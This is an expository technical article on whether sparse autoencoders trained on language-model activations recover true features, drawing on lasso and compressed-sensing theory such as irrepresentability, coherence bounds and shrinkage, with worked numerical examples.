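# What sparse regression theory says about whether sparse autoencoders recover true features

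## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of recovering true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that these directions are the features the larger network works with, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. Statisticians and engineers studied the underlying problem long before language models, under the names sparse coding, dictionary learning and compressed sensing. They have proved theorems about when one can recover the pieces of a sparse sum.

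### Features as directions

At each layer, a language model turns every token of its input (a word or part of a word) into an activation vector x, a list of d numbers. In large models, d is in the thousands. Interpreting x one number, or "neuron", at a time mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models rarely cleanly match a single property of the input. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

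Their explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, x breaks down into features that make sense separately, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space, which need not line up with any neuron. When several features are present, x is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) lists similar later findings: simple linear classifiers can recover sentiment or the state of a board game from activations, and pushing activations along a chosen direction changes what a model writes. These results are good evidence that some features are directions, but much weaker evidence that all of them are.

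A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can write about almost anything presumably needs more than a few thousand concepts. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

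Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out a simple case that shows why sparsity matters. Two yes-or-no features share a single number, equal to the first feature minus the second. If a positive number is read as "first feature on" and a negative one as "second feature on", the only mistakes come when both features are on and cancel. If each is on independently with probability p, that happens with probability p². When p is small, this readout explains nearly all the variance of each feature, whereas the best linear readout never explains more than half.

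Nearly all the theory assumes the model x = Az. The matrix A, called the true dictionary, has d rows and M columns, where M is the number of features and is usually much larger than d. Each column a_i, called an atom, is a feature direction of length one. The vector z lists how active each feature is on the given input. Its entries are nonnegative, and at most k of them are nonzero. A true feature is a direction a_i together with its activation z_i. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, formally state the linear representation hypothesis as this equation, with an added condition that keeps small groups of atoms from nearly cancelling one another.

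### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The encoder of an SAE maps an input x to h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then computes a reconstruction x̂ = Dh + c, where D is the learned dictionary and c is a learned offset. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit with its own encoder direction (a row of W) and its own atom (a column of D). The vector h is called the code for x, and the positions of its nonzero entries are its support. L0 counts the nonzero entries, and L1 adds up their absolute values.

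In the standard design, training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code times a constant λ, which sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty can fall without the code becoming sparser. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Fixing the length of each atom at one prevents this.

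In an example with d = 3 and four latents, the atoms are the three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a fourth unit vector, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). These are also the true feature directions. Only the fourth feature is active, with value 3, so x = (2, 2, 1). Each encoder direction equals the matching atom, every entry of b is −1, and there is no offset c.

- **Encoding.** The dot products of x with the four atoms are 2, 2, 1 and 3. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU gives the code h = (1, 1, 0, 2).
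- **Decoding.** One times the first atom, plus one times the second, plus two times the fourth gives x̂ = (7/3, 7/3, 2/3).

The squared error is 1/3, and the squared length of x is 9, so the SAE misses less than 4% of the signal. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.73. But the code is wrong, because three latents are active where only one feature was, and the latent that should be active has a value of 2 instead of 3. The true code (0, 0, 0, 3) would have had a loss of 0.30, so the encoder is at fault in this case, not the loss.

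Two newer designs change the rule for which latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, with no L1 penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this design to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A JumpReLU SAE, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, sets every output below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, with the biases removed, TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with any threshold between 2 and 3 both return exactly the true code.

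### Three separate questions

Even if x = Az holds, whether an SAE recovers the true features depends on three things, and different theorems apply to each.

**Given the true dictionary, is the sparse code unique, and does an L1 penalty find it?** In the example, every non-negative code that reproduces (2, 2, 1) exactly has the form (2c, 2c, c, 3 − 3c), for some c between 0 and 1. At c = 0 one latent is active, at c = 1 three are, and in between all four are. If at most two features can be active at once, only the true code, c = 0, remains. The entries add up to 3 + 2c, so the true code also has the smallest L1 norm, and minimising L1 among exact reconstructions finds it. This example is an easy case, and in general the answer depends on how the atoms overlap. The classical conditions, irrepresentability and the restricted isometry property, are two ways of limiting that overlap.

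A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data under the stated assumptions, up to reordering the atoms and changing their sign or scale. Without a sparsity assumption, no dictionary is identifiable, because for any invertible matrix R, the dictionary AR with codes R⁻¹z produces the same activations as A with codes z. Sparsity rules out most but not all of these alternatives, because R⁻¹z will usually have many nonzero entries. Peng and colleagues point out that no method can separate two features that are active on exactly the same inputs.

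A trained SAE may fail to recover the true features for two reasons. First, classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE makes one pass through a fixed encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover the correct codes for every sparse input, even where exact recovery is possible. Second, training must find the dictionary by gradient descent, which may stop at a poor solution. The paper's experiments are designed to separate these difficulties by comparing settings where the true codes are known, the dictionary is known, or neither is known.

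It would be convenient if low reconstruction error settled any of this. It doesn't, and there is a counterexample for each question.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that some dictionaries do not uniquely determine the code, however good the reconstruction is. For any continuous sparse encoder that activates every atom of such a dictionary, another encoder meets the same error tolerance but activates different latents on a portion of the inputs. The theorem does not show that training produces such dictionaries.

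Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in a footnote. An SAE with infinitely many latents, only one active at a time, could have a dictionary atom for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly but reveal no structure.

The clearest evidence about training comes from synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations in which 20 features were active on average. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that shares its budget of active latents across a batch of inputs, was one of these three and found only 3 of the 3,200 features.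 TopK recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to find the true dictionary, but the other three training procedures did not find it. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

Explaining 67% or 71% of the variance does not make for a very low error, since the true dictionary with the true codes would explain all of it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, provides evidence that does not have this weakness. The SAEs with the best reconstruction were matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract what each explains before choosing the next, and they were among those that recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin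 and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they were exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions.

### Measuring recovery

When the true features are known, researchers can measure recovery directly. The simplest way is to find the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction a_i (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) and count the feature as recovered if the similarity passes a cut-off such as 0.8 or 0.9. The cut-off has to be high because moderate matches occur by chance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the nearest one to any given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 to it.

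With nearest-match scores, one atom lying between two similar features can count as the match for both. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing atoms with true features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averaging over the pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute it from the absolute cosines between atom and feature directions. O'Neill and colleagues also apply it to codes, using the correlation between true and learned activations across many inputs. Dictionary MCC and code MCC are different measurements, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one is meant.

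A third family of scores measures whether latents are active on the right inputs. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its matching feature is truly active. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are. The same scores can be applied to the support of a single code. In the three-dimensional example, one of the three active latents is correct, so precision is 1/3, while recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Peng and colleagues define "direction recovery" by a cosine cut-off and "activation recovery" by an F1 cut-off, and let the threshold for counting a latent as active vary.

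An SAE can learn accurate feature directions and still be inaccurate about when those features are active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE they tried. Their explanation is that strong activations make a direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell from the interference of other features.

### Working without an answer key

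None of these scores can be computed for a real language model, because nobody knows its A or z. Researchers mostly use indirect tests instead, such as whether a person or another model can describe what activates a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and argues for keeping recovery separate from interpretability, faithfulness to the model's own computation, and practical usefulness, since success at one does not imply success at another. Results from Korznikov and colleagues support this distinction. On activations from real language models, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or atoms had to stay at or near random starting values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of the model's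 knowledge. Because these tests barely separate learned directions from nearly random ones, they cannot establish that an SAE has found the true features.

One of the two remaining substitutes is synthetic data, where the true features are known by construction. Researchers who use it must assume that x = Az and guess how many features there are, how common they are and how they occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails when the hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. They acknowledge that passing is less informative, since real activations may have structure that the benchmark doesn't simulate.

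The other substitute is agreement between training runs. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable, in a statistical sense, if two independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. Researchers can compare runs without knowing the true features, and if two runs give different dictionaries, at least one of them is wrong. But agreement doesn't show that a dictionary is right. Principal component analysis, which summarises data by perpendicular directions, gives the same answer every time on the same data, even if the true features overlap heavily and so can't be perpendicular.

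### Whether there are true features at all

The existence of a true dictionary is an assumption, and even the word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last definition and admitted that it was slightly circular. Peng and colleagues proved that if x = Az holds and the features occur in rich enough combinations, no other comparably economical dictionary reproduces the activations exactly. They acknowledge that this does not prove that such features exist.

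The main doubt is that some concepts may not be single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and the circle of days looks irreducible by their tests. Their experiments altering the circles indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for calendar arithmetic.

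When activations lie on a circle, there is no single correct dictionary for an SAE to recover. Two perpendicular directions span the circle's plane, but then most points need several active latents, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Using many atoms, each covering a short arc, lowers the penalty. Rotating all those atoms by a few degrees gives a different dictionary that fits about as well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and ages too, and report that trained SAEs cover such shapes with a fragmented mixture of broad and local atoms. They suggest that runs may disagree because several coverings of the same shape are equally valid.

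How much of the theory this undermines depends on how common such features are, which nobody has established. Engels and colleagues keep the sparse sum but let each term occupy a few dimensions instead of one, so x = Az may still hold with groups of atoms in place of single ones. Curvature also can't explain every failure. Every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is a straight line by design, yet the best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

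## When an L1 penalty picks the right features from a known dictionary

Suppose an SAE already has the true dictionary, so that D = A and the only open question is which code belongs to each activation vector. This is the easiest version of the recovery problem, and the one that statisticians understand best. For a given x, they look for the non-negative code h that minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

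This problem, the non-negative lasso, is the SAE loss with the dictionary fixed and the encoder removed. (The ½ simplifies the algebra, and λ here corresponds to 2λ in the earlier loss.) No encoder can achieve a lower loss than this minimiser, so if the lasso activates the wrong atoms, an SAE that minimised the same loss perfectly would activate them too.

Statisticians usually use the lasso to explain one quantity with many candidate predictors, using n observations. In the SAE setting, the atoms are the predictors and the d coordinates of x are the observations, so theorems about large n become theorems about large d. Each token is a separate regression problem with thousands of observations and often many more predictors. Training on more text adds more of these problems but doesn't make any of them easier.

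### Which atoms switch on

The residual r = x − Dh is the part of x that the code leaves unexplained. Raising h_j slightly reduces the error term at the rate d_jᵀr and increases the penalty at the rate λ. At the minimum, no small change to h_j can reduce the total, so d_jᵀr = λ for every active atom and d_jᵀr ≤ λ for every inactive one. *Strong Rules for Discarding Predictors in Lasso-type Problems* (Tibshirani, Bien and colleagues, 2010) gives the version for codes of either sign, in which d_jᵀr is λ or −λ for active atoms and anywhere from −λ to λ for inactive ones.

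Because the problem is convex, any code that meets these conditions is a minimiser. To find out whether the lasso recovers the true support S, one can therefore assume that it does and look for a contradiction. Let D_S contain only the active atoms, which must be linearly independent, and let G = D_SᵀD_S be the table of their overlaps with one another. With no noise, x = D_S z_S. The condition for active atoms then becomes G(z_S − h_S) = λ1, where 1 is a vector of ones, and so

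h_S = z_S − λG⁻¹1

If the active atoms are perpendicular, G is the identity matrix and every activation comes out too small by exactly λ. This is shrinkage, which the next section takes up. For choosing the right atoms, what matters is the residual that shrinkage leaves behind, λD_S G⁻¹1. An inactive atom d_j stays off only if its overlap with this residual is at most λ, which means

d_jᵀD_S G⁻¹1 ≤ 1

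The penalty weight λ has cancelled. If a single inactive atom breaks this inequality, no positive λ gives the true support for that input.

The left-hand side is the sum of the weights in the best approximation of d_j by a linear combination of the active atoms. This sum must not exceed 1. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named this the irrepresentable condition because the active atoms must not represent an inactive atom too fully. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, give the version above for non-negative codes, with a strict inequality that rules out ties.

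### An example with three atoms

Suppose two true features lie along the first two axes, e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0), and both are active with strength 1, so x = (1, 1, 0). The dictionary also contains d₃ = (c, c, √(1 − 2c²)), whose feature is absent and whose overlap with each active atom is c. Since e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular, the weights on them that best approximate d₃ are c and c, and the condition is 2c ≤ 1.

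At c = 0.4, the total is 0.8 and the false atom stays inactive. For every λ below 1, the lasso returns (1 − λ, 1 − λ, 0), which has the right support but weaker activations.

At c = 0.6 the total is 1.2. If only the true atoms were active, shrinkage would leave a residual of (λ, λ, 0). Adding a little of d₃ would then reduce the error at the rate 1.2λ, for a penalty of only λ, so d₃ switches on. Solving the conditions with all three atoms active gives the code

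(1 − 1.43λ, 1 − 1.43λ, 0.71λ)

The false activation is small when λ is small, but it is above zero for every λ between 0 and 1.2. The true activations fall faster than they did at c = 0.4, because d₃ now explains part of the input that they explained before, and they reach zero at λ = 0.7. Between λ = 0.7 and λ = 1.2, only the false atom is active, and at λ = 1.2 it switches off too.

Lowering λ therefore reduces the mistake without removing it. Minimising L1 subject to exact reconstruction does remove it, because the three atoms are linearly independent and only the true code reproduces x. Slawski and Hein explain the difference in general terms. L1 minimisation among exact reconstructions succeeds if some vector w has an overlap of exactly 1 with every active atom and less than 1 with every inactive one. Irrepresentability also requires w to be a combination of the active atoms. In the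 example, w = (1, 1, −1) meets the first condition, since its overlap with d₃ is 0.67, but its nonzero third coordinate means it is not a combination of e₁ and e₂.

If we tilt the third atom into that plane, so that d₃ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, the third coordinate of w no longer matters and the total is 1.41. The input is then √2 times d₃, so the true code (1, 1, 0) and the merged code (0, 0, 1.41) both reproduce it perfectly. The merged code has the smaller L1 norm (1.41 versus 2), so the lasso returns (0, 0, 1.41 − λ) even with λ near zero.

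A search for the sparsest exact code would also favor the merged code, which has an L0 of 1 instead of 2. In the earlier example with x = (2, 2, 1), the same preference gave the right answer because the diagonal atom was the true feature. A single activation vector isn't enough to distinguish the two situations. The problem becomes serious if training produces merged atoms, as it may for parent and child features that often occur together.

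When reconstruction is exact, L1 minimisation recovers every code with at most k nonzero entries if and only if the dictionary has the null space property of order k (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026, *Compressive Sensing*). The property holds if, whenever the weighted atoms sum to zero for a set of coefficients that are not all zero, any k of the coefficients account for less than half of the set's total absolute value. With the merged atom in the plane, the coefficients (1, 1, −1.41) make the atoms cancel, and any two of them account for more than half of the total, so L1 minimisation fails to recover some codes with two nonzero entries.

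### Positive codes and signed codes

Most of the classical theory allows codes of either sign. An atom that points away from the residual can then enter with a negative coefficient, so it is as useful as one that points towards the residual. The condition becomes |d_jᵀD_S G⁻¹ sign(z_S)| ≤ 1, where sign(z_S) replaces each active entry by +1 or −1. Tropp (2005) attributes the signed condition for real numbers to J.-J. Fuchs and extends it to complex numbers in *Recovery of Short, Complex Linear Combinations via ℓ1 Minimization*.

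Tropp's later work uses a stricter test that adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it covers every pattern of signs at once. Zhao and Yu kept the signs in their condition and studied what happens as the number of observations grows. They proved that if the condition holds by some margin, the lasso with a suitable λ finds the right support and signs with probability approaching 1. If the condition fails, a false predictor may stay indistinguishable from the true ones, in their words, "with any amount of data and any amount of regularization".

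The table applies the three tests to inactive atoms with different overlaps, when e₁ and e₂ are active and positive.

| Overlaps with e₁ and e₂ | Non-negative lasso: sum | Signed lasso, both features positive: absolute sum | Signed lasso, any signs: sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, stays off | 0.8, stays off | 0.8, passes |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2, switches on | 1.2, switches on | 1.2, fails |
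| −0.6, −0.6 | −1.2, stays off | 1.2, switches on | 1.2, fails |
| 0.7, −0.7 | 0, stays off | 0, stays off | 1.4, fails |

Restricting codes to non-negative values makes the condition one-sided, so an atom opposed to the active ones does not violate it. In the superposition example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single number, and their atoms point in exactly opposite directions. With signed codes, the same input could mean that the first feature is positive or that the second is negative. Requiring non-negative codes removes this ambiguity, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

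Itoh, Duarte and Parente (2015), in *Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling*, give the one-sided condition a geometric form. A flat surface passes through the tips of the active atoms, and the inactive atom stays off if its projection onto the space those atoms span is on the same side of that surface as the origin. In the three-atom example, the surface is the line through e₁ and e₂, and the projection (c, c) crosses it at c = 0.5.

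The one-sided condition helps only a little when atoms are randomly oriented. About half the atoms have a negative inner product with the residual, so they can't be wrongly selected. The other half can still violate the condition, and a single violation is enough to make the recovered support wrong.

A non-negativity constraint can sometimes replace the L1 penalty. Slawski and Hein prove that when all atoms overlap positively with one another, non-negative least squares without an L1 term can perform about as well as the lasso. Random atoms do not have this property. Once there are well over twice as many atoms as dimensions, non-negative combinations of random atoms almost certainly reach every point in the space, so the constraint excludes nothing. The dictionaries discussed below have 8 and 32 times as many atoms as dimensions, so if their atoms were random, selection would depend entirely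 on the penalty.

### What noise adds

Real activations are unlikely to be exact sparse sums. Itoh and colleagues allow an arbitrary error e, so that x = D_S z_S + e, and show that the lasso finds exactly the true support if two inequalities hold:

- **Active atoms stay on.** The least-squares coefficient of each active atom must exceed its shrinkage, the matching entry of λG⁻¹1. This puts a ceiling on λ.
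- **Inactive atoms stay off.** For each inactive atom, d_jᵀe⊥ must be less than λ(1 − d_jᵀD_S G⁻¹1), where e⊥ is the part of the error that the active atoms cannot explain. This puts a floor under λ.

At c = 0.4, the bracket in the second inequality equals 0.2. An error of size ε along the third axis overlaps with d₃ by 0.82ε, so this false atom stays off only while ε is below 0.24λ. With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.03 switches it on. Raising λ to 0.5 keeps d₃ off for errors up to 0.12 but halves both true activations. An error in the opposite direction never switches d₃ on.

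For some inputs, the lower limit on λ is higher than the upper limit, so no λ picks the right features. Both limits also vary from input to input, but SAE training normally uses a single λ for all inputs.

Itoh and colleagues tested these inequalities on a hyperspectral image of a painting, with five paints as atoms and 370 wavelengths as dimensions. They report that the inequalities predicted almost perfectly where the lasso would pick the right paints. They determined the right paints by fitting every combination of up to three paints to each pixel, which would be infeasible with a hundred thousand atoms.

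### A guarantee for every support

Checking irrepresentability requires knowing the true support, which is what we are trying to find. A guarantee that covers every support needs a cruder measure, usually the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms.

With k active atoms, the absolute overlaps of d_j with them add up to at most kμ. Overlaps among the active atoms can magnify this by a factor of at most 1/(1 − (k − 1)μ). The total weight is therefore at most kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ), which is below 1 whenever

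k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The bound is conservative. In the three-atom example with c = 0.4, it equals 1.75, so it guarantees recovery only when one feature is active, although the lasso also succeeds with two.

A realistic example is an SAE with M = 131,072 latents in d = 4,096 dimensions, which Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. If its atoms were random, the largest overlap among all 8.6 billion pairs would be about 0.10, and the guarantee would cover only 5 active features. Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, put the coherence of random atoms lower, at about √(2 ln M / d), or 0.076 here, which would allow up to 7 active features. However, their formula fits the largest overlap between one atom and all the others, not the largest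 among all pairs. Even an ideally arranged dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 1/√d, or 0.016, which raises the limit to 32. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their SAEs to use about 32, 64 or 128 latents per token.

The lasso can find the true support even when coherence is high. Suppose every two atoms have the same positive overlap r. The total weight is then kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is below 1 for every k when r is below 1. With r = 0.9 and 16 active features it is 0.993, so the lasso still succeeds, though with almost no room for noise. The coherence bound would guarantee recovery only when a single feature is active. Tropp (2006) warns in *Just Relax* that coherence is only a quick way to check the conditions of his theorems, and that more sophisticated techniques give much stronger results.

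### Typical supports are much easier

The coherence bound must hold for the worst support, where every active atom overlaps positively with the same inactive one. Such supports are rare when the atoms are random, because an inactive atom usually overlaps positively with some active atoms and negatively with others, and the overlaps partly cancel. Their sum is typically about √(k/d), so it grows with √k rather than k. For k = 64 and d = 4,096, it is 0.125. The largest of 131,072 such sums is about five times that, or 0.6, which is still below 1.

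Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, made this precise for dictionaries whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. In large problems, the lasso can recover the support with probability approaching 1 if d is above

2k ln(M − k) + k + 1

by any fixed proportion, provided the active entries are large enough relative to the noise. If d is below the threshold by a fixed proportion, the probability of success approaches zero. At the size of the Llama SAE, the threshold allows about 166 active features, compared with 5 under the coherence guarantee.

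Candès and Plan obtain a similar result for fixed dictionaries. They assume modest coherence and a support drawn at random from all sets of k atoms. Irrepresentability then holds with high probability, and the lasso recovers the exact support if the active entries are not too small. Their model also gives the entries random signs, which helps the overlaps between atoms cancel. SAE codes are all positive, so a dictionary whose atoms tend to point in similar directions would lose some of this cancellation.

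How well these results apply to language models depends mostly on which features occur together. Features in text presumably don't co-occur at random. A passage about cooking, for example, will activate many related features. If related features also have similar directions, the supports that are rare in the theory could be common in real text.

Wainwright's threshold also applies to the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, which used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active features on average. Recovering 20 active features from a dictionary of that size takes about 344 dimensions, so with only 100, a lasso would nearly always misidentify which features were active, even if given the true dictionary. Yet the TopK SAE learned 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common. An SAE evidently doesn't need exact codes to learn accurate directions, presumably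 because errors on individual inputs average out over the training data.

### Accurate codes with the wrong support

When irrepresentability fails, the lasso can still come close to the true code. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) replaces irrepresentability with the weaker condition that no small group of atoms is too close to linearly dependent. The restricted isometry property is a stricter condition of this kind, and one version of it implies that all pairwise overlaps are below 1/3.

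Suppose each coordinate of x has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². In the most favourable case of the theorem, the squared L2 distance between the lasso's code and the true one is at most a constant times σ²k ln M. Someone who knew the support in advance would get an error of about σ²k. Not knowing the support therefore multiplies the error by at most a constant times ln M, where ln M is about 12 for the Llama SAE. In the same case, the lasso selects at most a constant multiple of k atoms, and with high probability these include every sufficiently strong true feature.

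In the three-atom example with c = 0.6, the code at λ = 0.1 is (0.86, 0.86, 0.07), which has the wrong support but is close to (1, 1, 0). Setting every activation below 0.5 to zero restores the true support. Meinshausen and Yu prove that such a cut-off works in general if the true activations are large enough relative to the errors. A JumpReLU SAE also applies a cut-off, but to its encoder's outputs rather than to a lasso solution. When the merged atom lies in the plane of the two true features, the three atoms are linearly dependent and the true features are missing from the code, so no cut-off helps.

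The theorem is more useful for understanding how the lasso behaves than for guaranteeing results at a given problem size. Its condition contains a constant of 18, which is squared, so groups of at least 324k atoms must be linearly independent. In 4,096 dimensions, that limits k to 12. Meinshausen and Yu expected that the constant could be improved, but the theorem would still apply only in the limit of large problems. "A constant multiple of k" could also mean that false atoms outnumber true ones. The false activations are small, so they might matter little to someone measuring how strongly a feature is active, but they matter more to someone who reads the list of active latents as an account of what the model represents.

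### Overlap in trained dictionaries

Researchers can measure the coherence of a learned dictionary, though not of a language model's true one. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the coherence of the dictionaries learned by TopK SAEs and by their own design, which adds a squared penalty on the code and adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent.

On Pythia 70M, a small research model, they trained SAEs with 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions. The TopK SAEs had a maximum coherence of 0.99, and the 90th percentile of their coherence scores was 0.33. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maximum was 1.000 to three decimals, so at least two atoms were practically identical. The median was between 0.10 and 0.13, and the 90th percentile was between 0.31 and 0.44. Their own design had a lower maximum on both models. Its 90th percentile was lower on Llama, at 0.14 to 0.22, but higher on Pythia, at 0.63 to 0.69.

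At a coherence of 0.99, the worst-case guarantee covers one active feature, and at 1 it covers none. But coherence is a maximum over billions of pairs of atoms, so a single duplicated atom can determine it, and duplicates may come from training instead of from the model's features. These SAEs were trained without the usual measures against dead latents, which never activate on the data, and 80–88% of the latents in the TopK SAEs on Llama were dead. Their dictionaries may not be representative of more carefully trained ones.

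A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions doesn't necessarily violate irrepresentability, although Chaudhry and colleagues also state that language-model dictionaries must violate it for that reason. A random dictionary of the same size as their Llama SAE would satisfy the condition for most supports of 64 features, despite having 32 times as many atoms as dimensions. Real dictionaries may well violate it, but their coherence scores don't establish whether they do. A direct test would take little compute. For each token, one could take the active latents, compute D_S G⁻¹1 from their atoms, and count the inactive atoms whose overlap with that vector is above 1. This would test the learned dictionary on the SAE's own supports, so it would give only indirect evidence about the true features.

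## Shrunken activations and dead latents

Even when the lasso picks exactly the right atoms, it gets their activations wrong. The code derived in the last section, h_S = z_S − λG⁻¹1, differs from the true code z_S by λG⁻¹1. This shrinkage depends on how the active atoms overlap, but not on how strongly they are active.

### What the penalty takes away

If the active atoms are perpendicular, each activation shrinks by exactly λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, a strong feature with a true activation of 10 comes out as 9.5, which is 5% too low. A weak feature at 0.6 comes out as 0.1, which is 83% too low, and a feature at 0.4 comes out as zero.

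In that last case, the bias in magnitude causes an error in the support, which is much harder to repair. If the support is right, refitting the activations by least squares without the penalty recovers their true values exactly in the absence of noise. But refitting can't restore a missing true atom, and it may make the other activations less accurate. In the three-atom example with c = 0.6 and λ = 0.9, only the false atom is active, and refitting raises its value from 0.3 to 1.2.

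The amount of shrinkage depends on how the active atoms overlap. If two active atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5, their activations each shrink by 0.67λ, but at −0.5 they each shrink by 2λ. Overlap can also make an activation too large. If all three features in the example are truly active, the activations of the two perpendicular ones shrink by 1.43λ each and the third grows by 0.71λ. The reconstruction is still always shorter than x, because its dot product with the residual is λ‖h‖₁, which is positive.

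An SAE could compensate for shrunken activations by lengthening its atoms, which is another reason to fix their length at one. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) suggested that constraint for networks trained on images. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its atom. This removes the incentive to rescale but not the shrinkage.

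### How researchers found and measured it

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) showed that this shrinkage was large in SAEs trained on a language model. They calculated that for a single feature with activation g, the best activation is g − cd/2 when the loss is the squared error divided by d, plus c times the L1 norm. With their settings of c = 0.002 and d = 512, a feature that didn't overlap with others would lose about 0.51. In the first five layers of Pythia 70M, the reconstructions were on average only 84–89% as long as the inputs, compared with 99.5% in the last layer.

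These ratios overstate the bias somewhat, because any imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than its input, even without a penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore defined the relative reconstruction bias γ. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve, so γ = 1 means no overall bias and γ < 1 means shrinkage. It equals the average of ‖x̂‖² divided by the average of x̂ᵀx. For exact lasso codes, this becomes

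γ = E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + λE‖h‖₁)

where E denotes an average over inputs. It is below 1 whenever any latent is active.

γ ranged from 0.72 with about 11 active latents to 0.90 with about 330 for ordinary L1 SAEs on the layer 20 attention outputs of Gemma 7B, an open Google model. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a γ of about 0.98 for SAEs on a chess-playing model and 0.80 for SAEs on an Othello-playing model.

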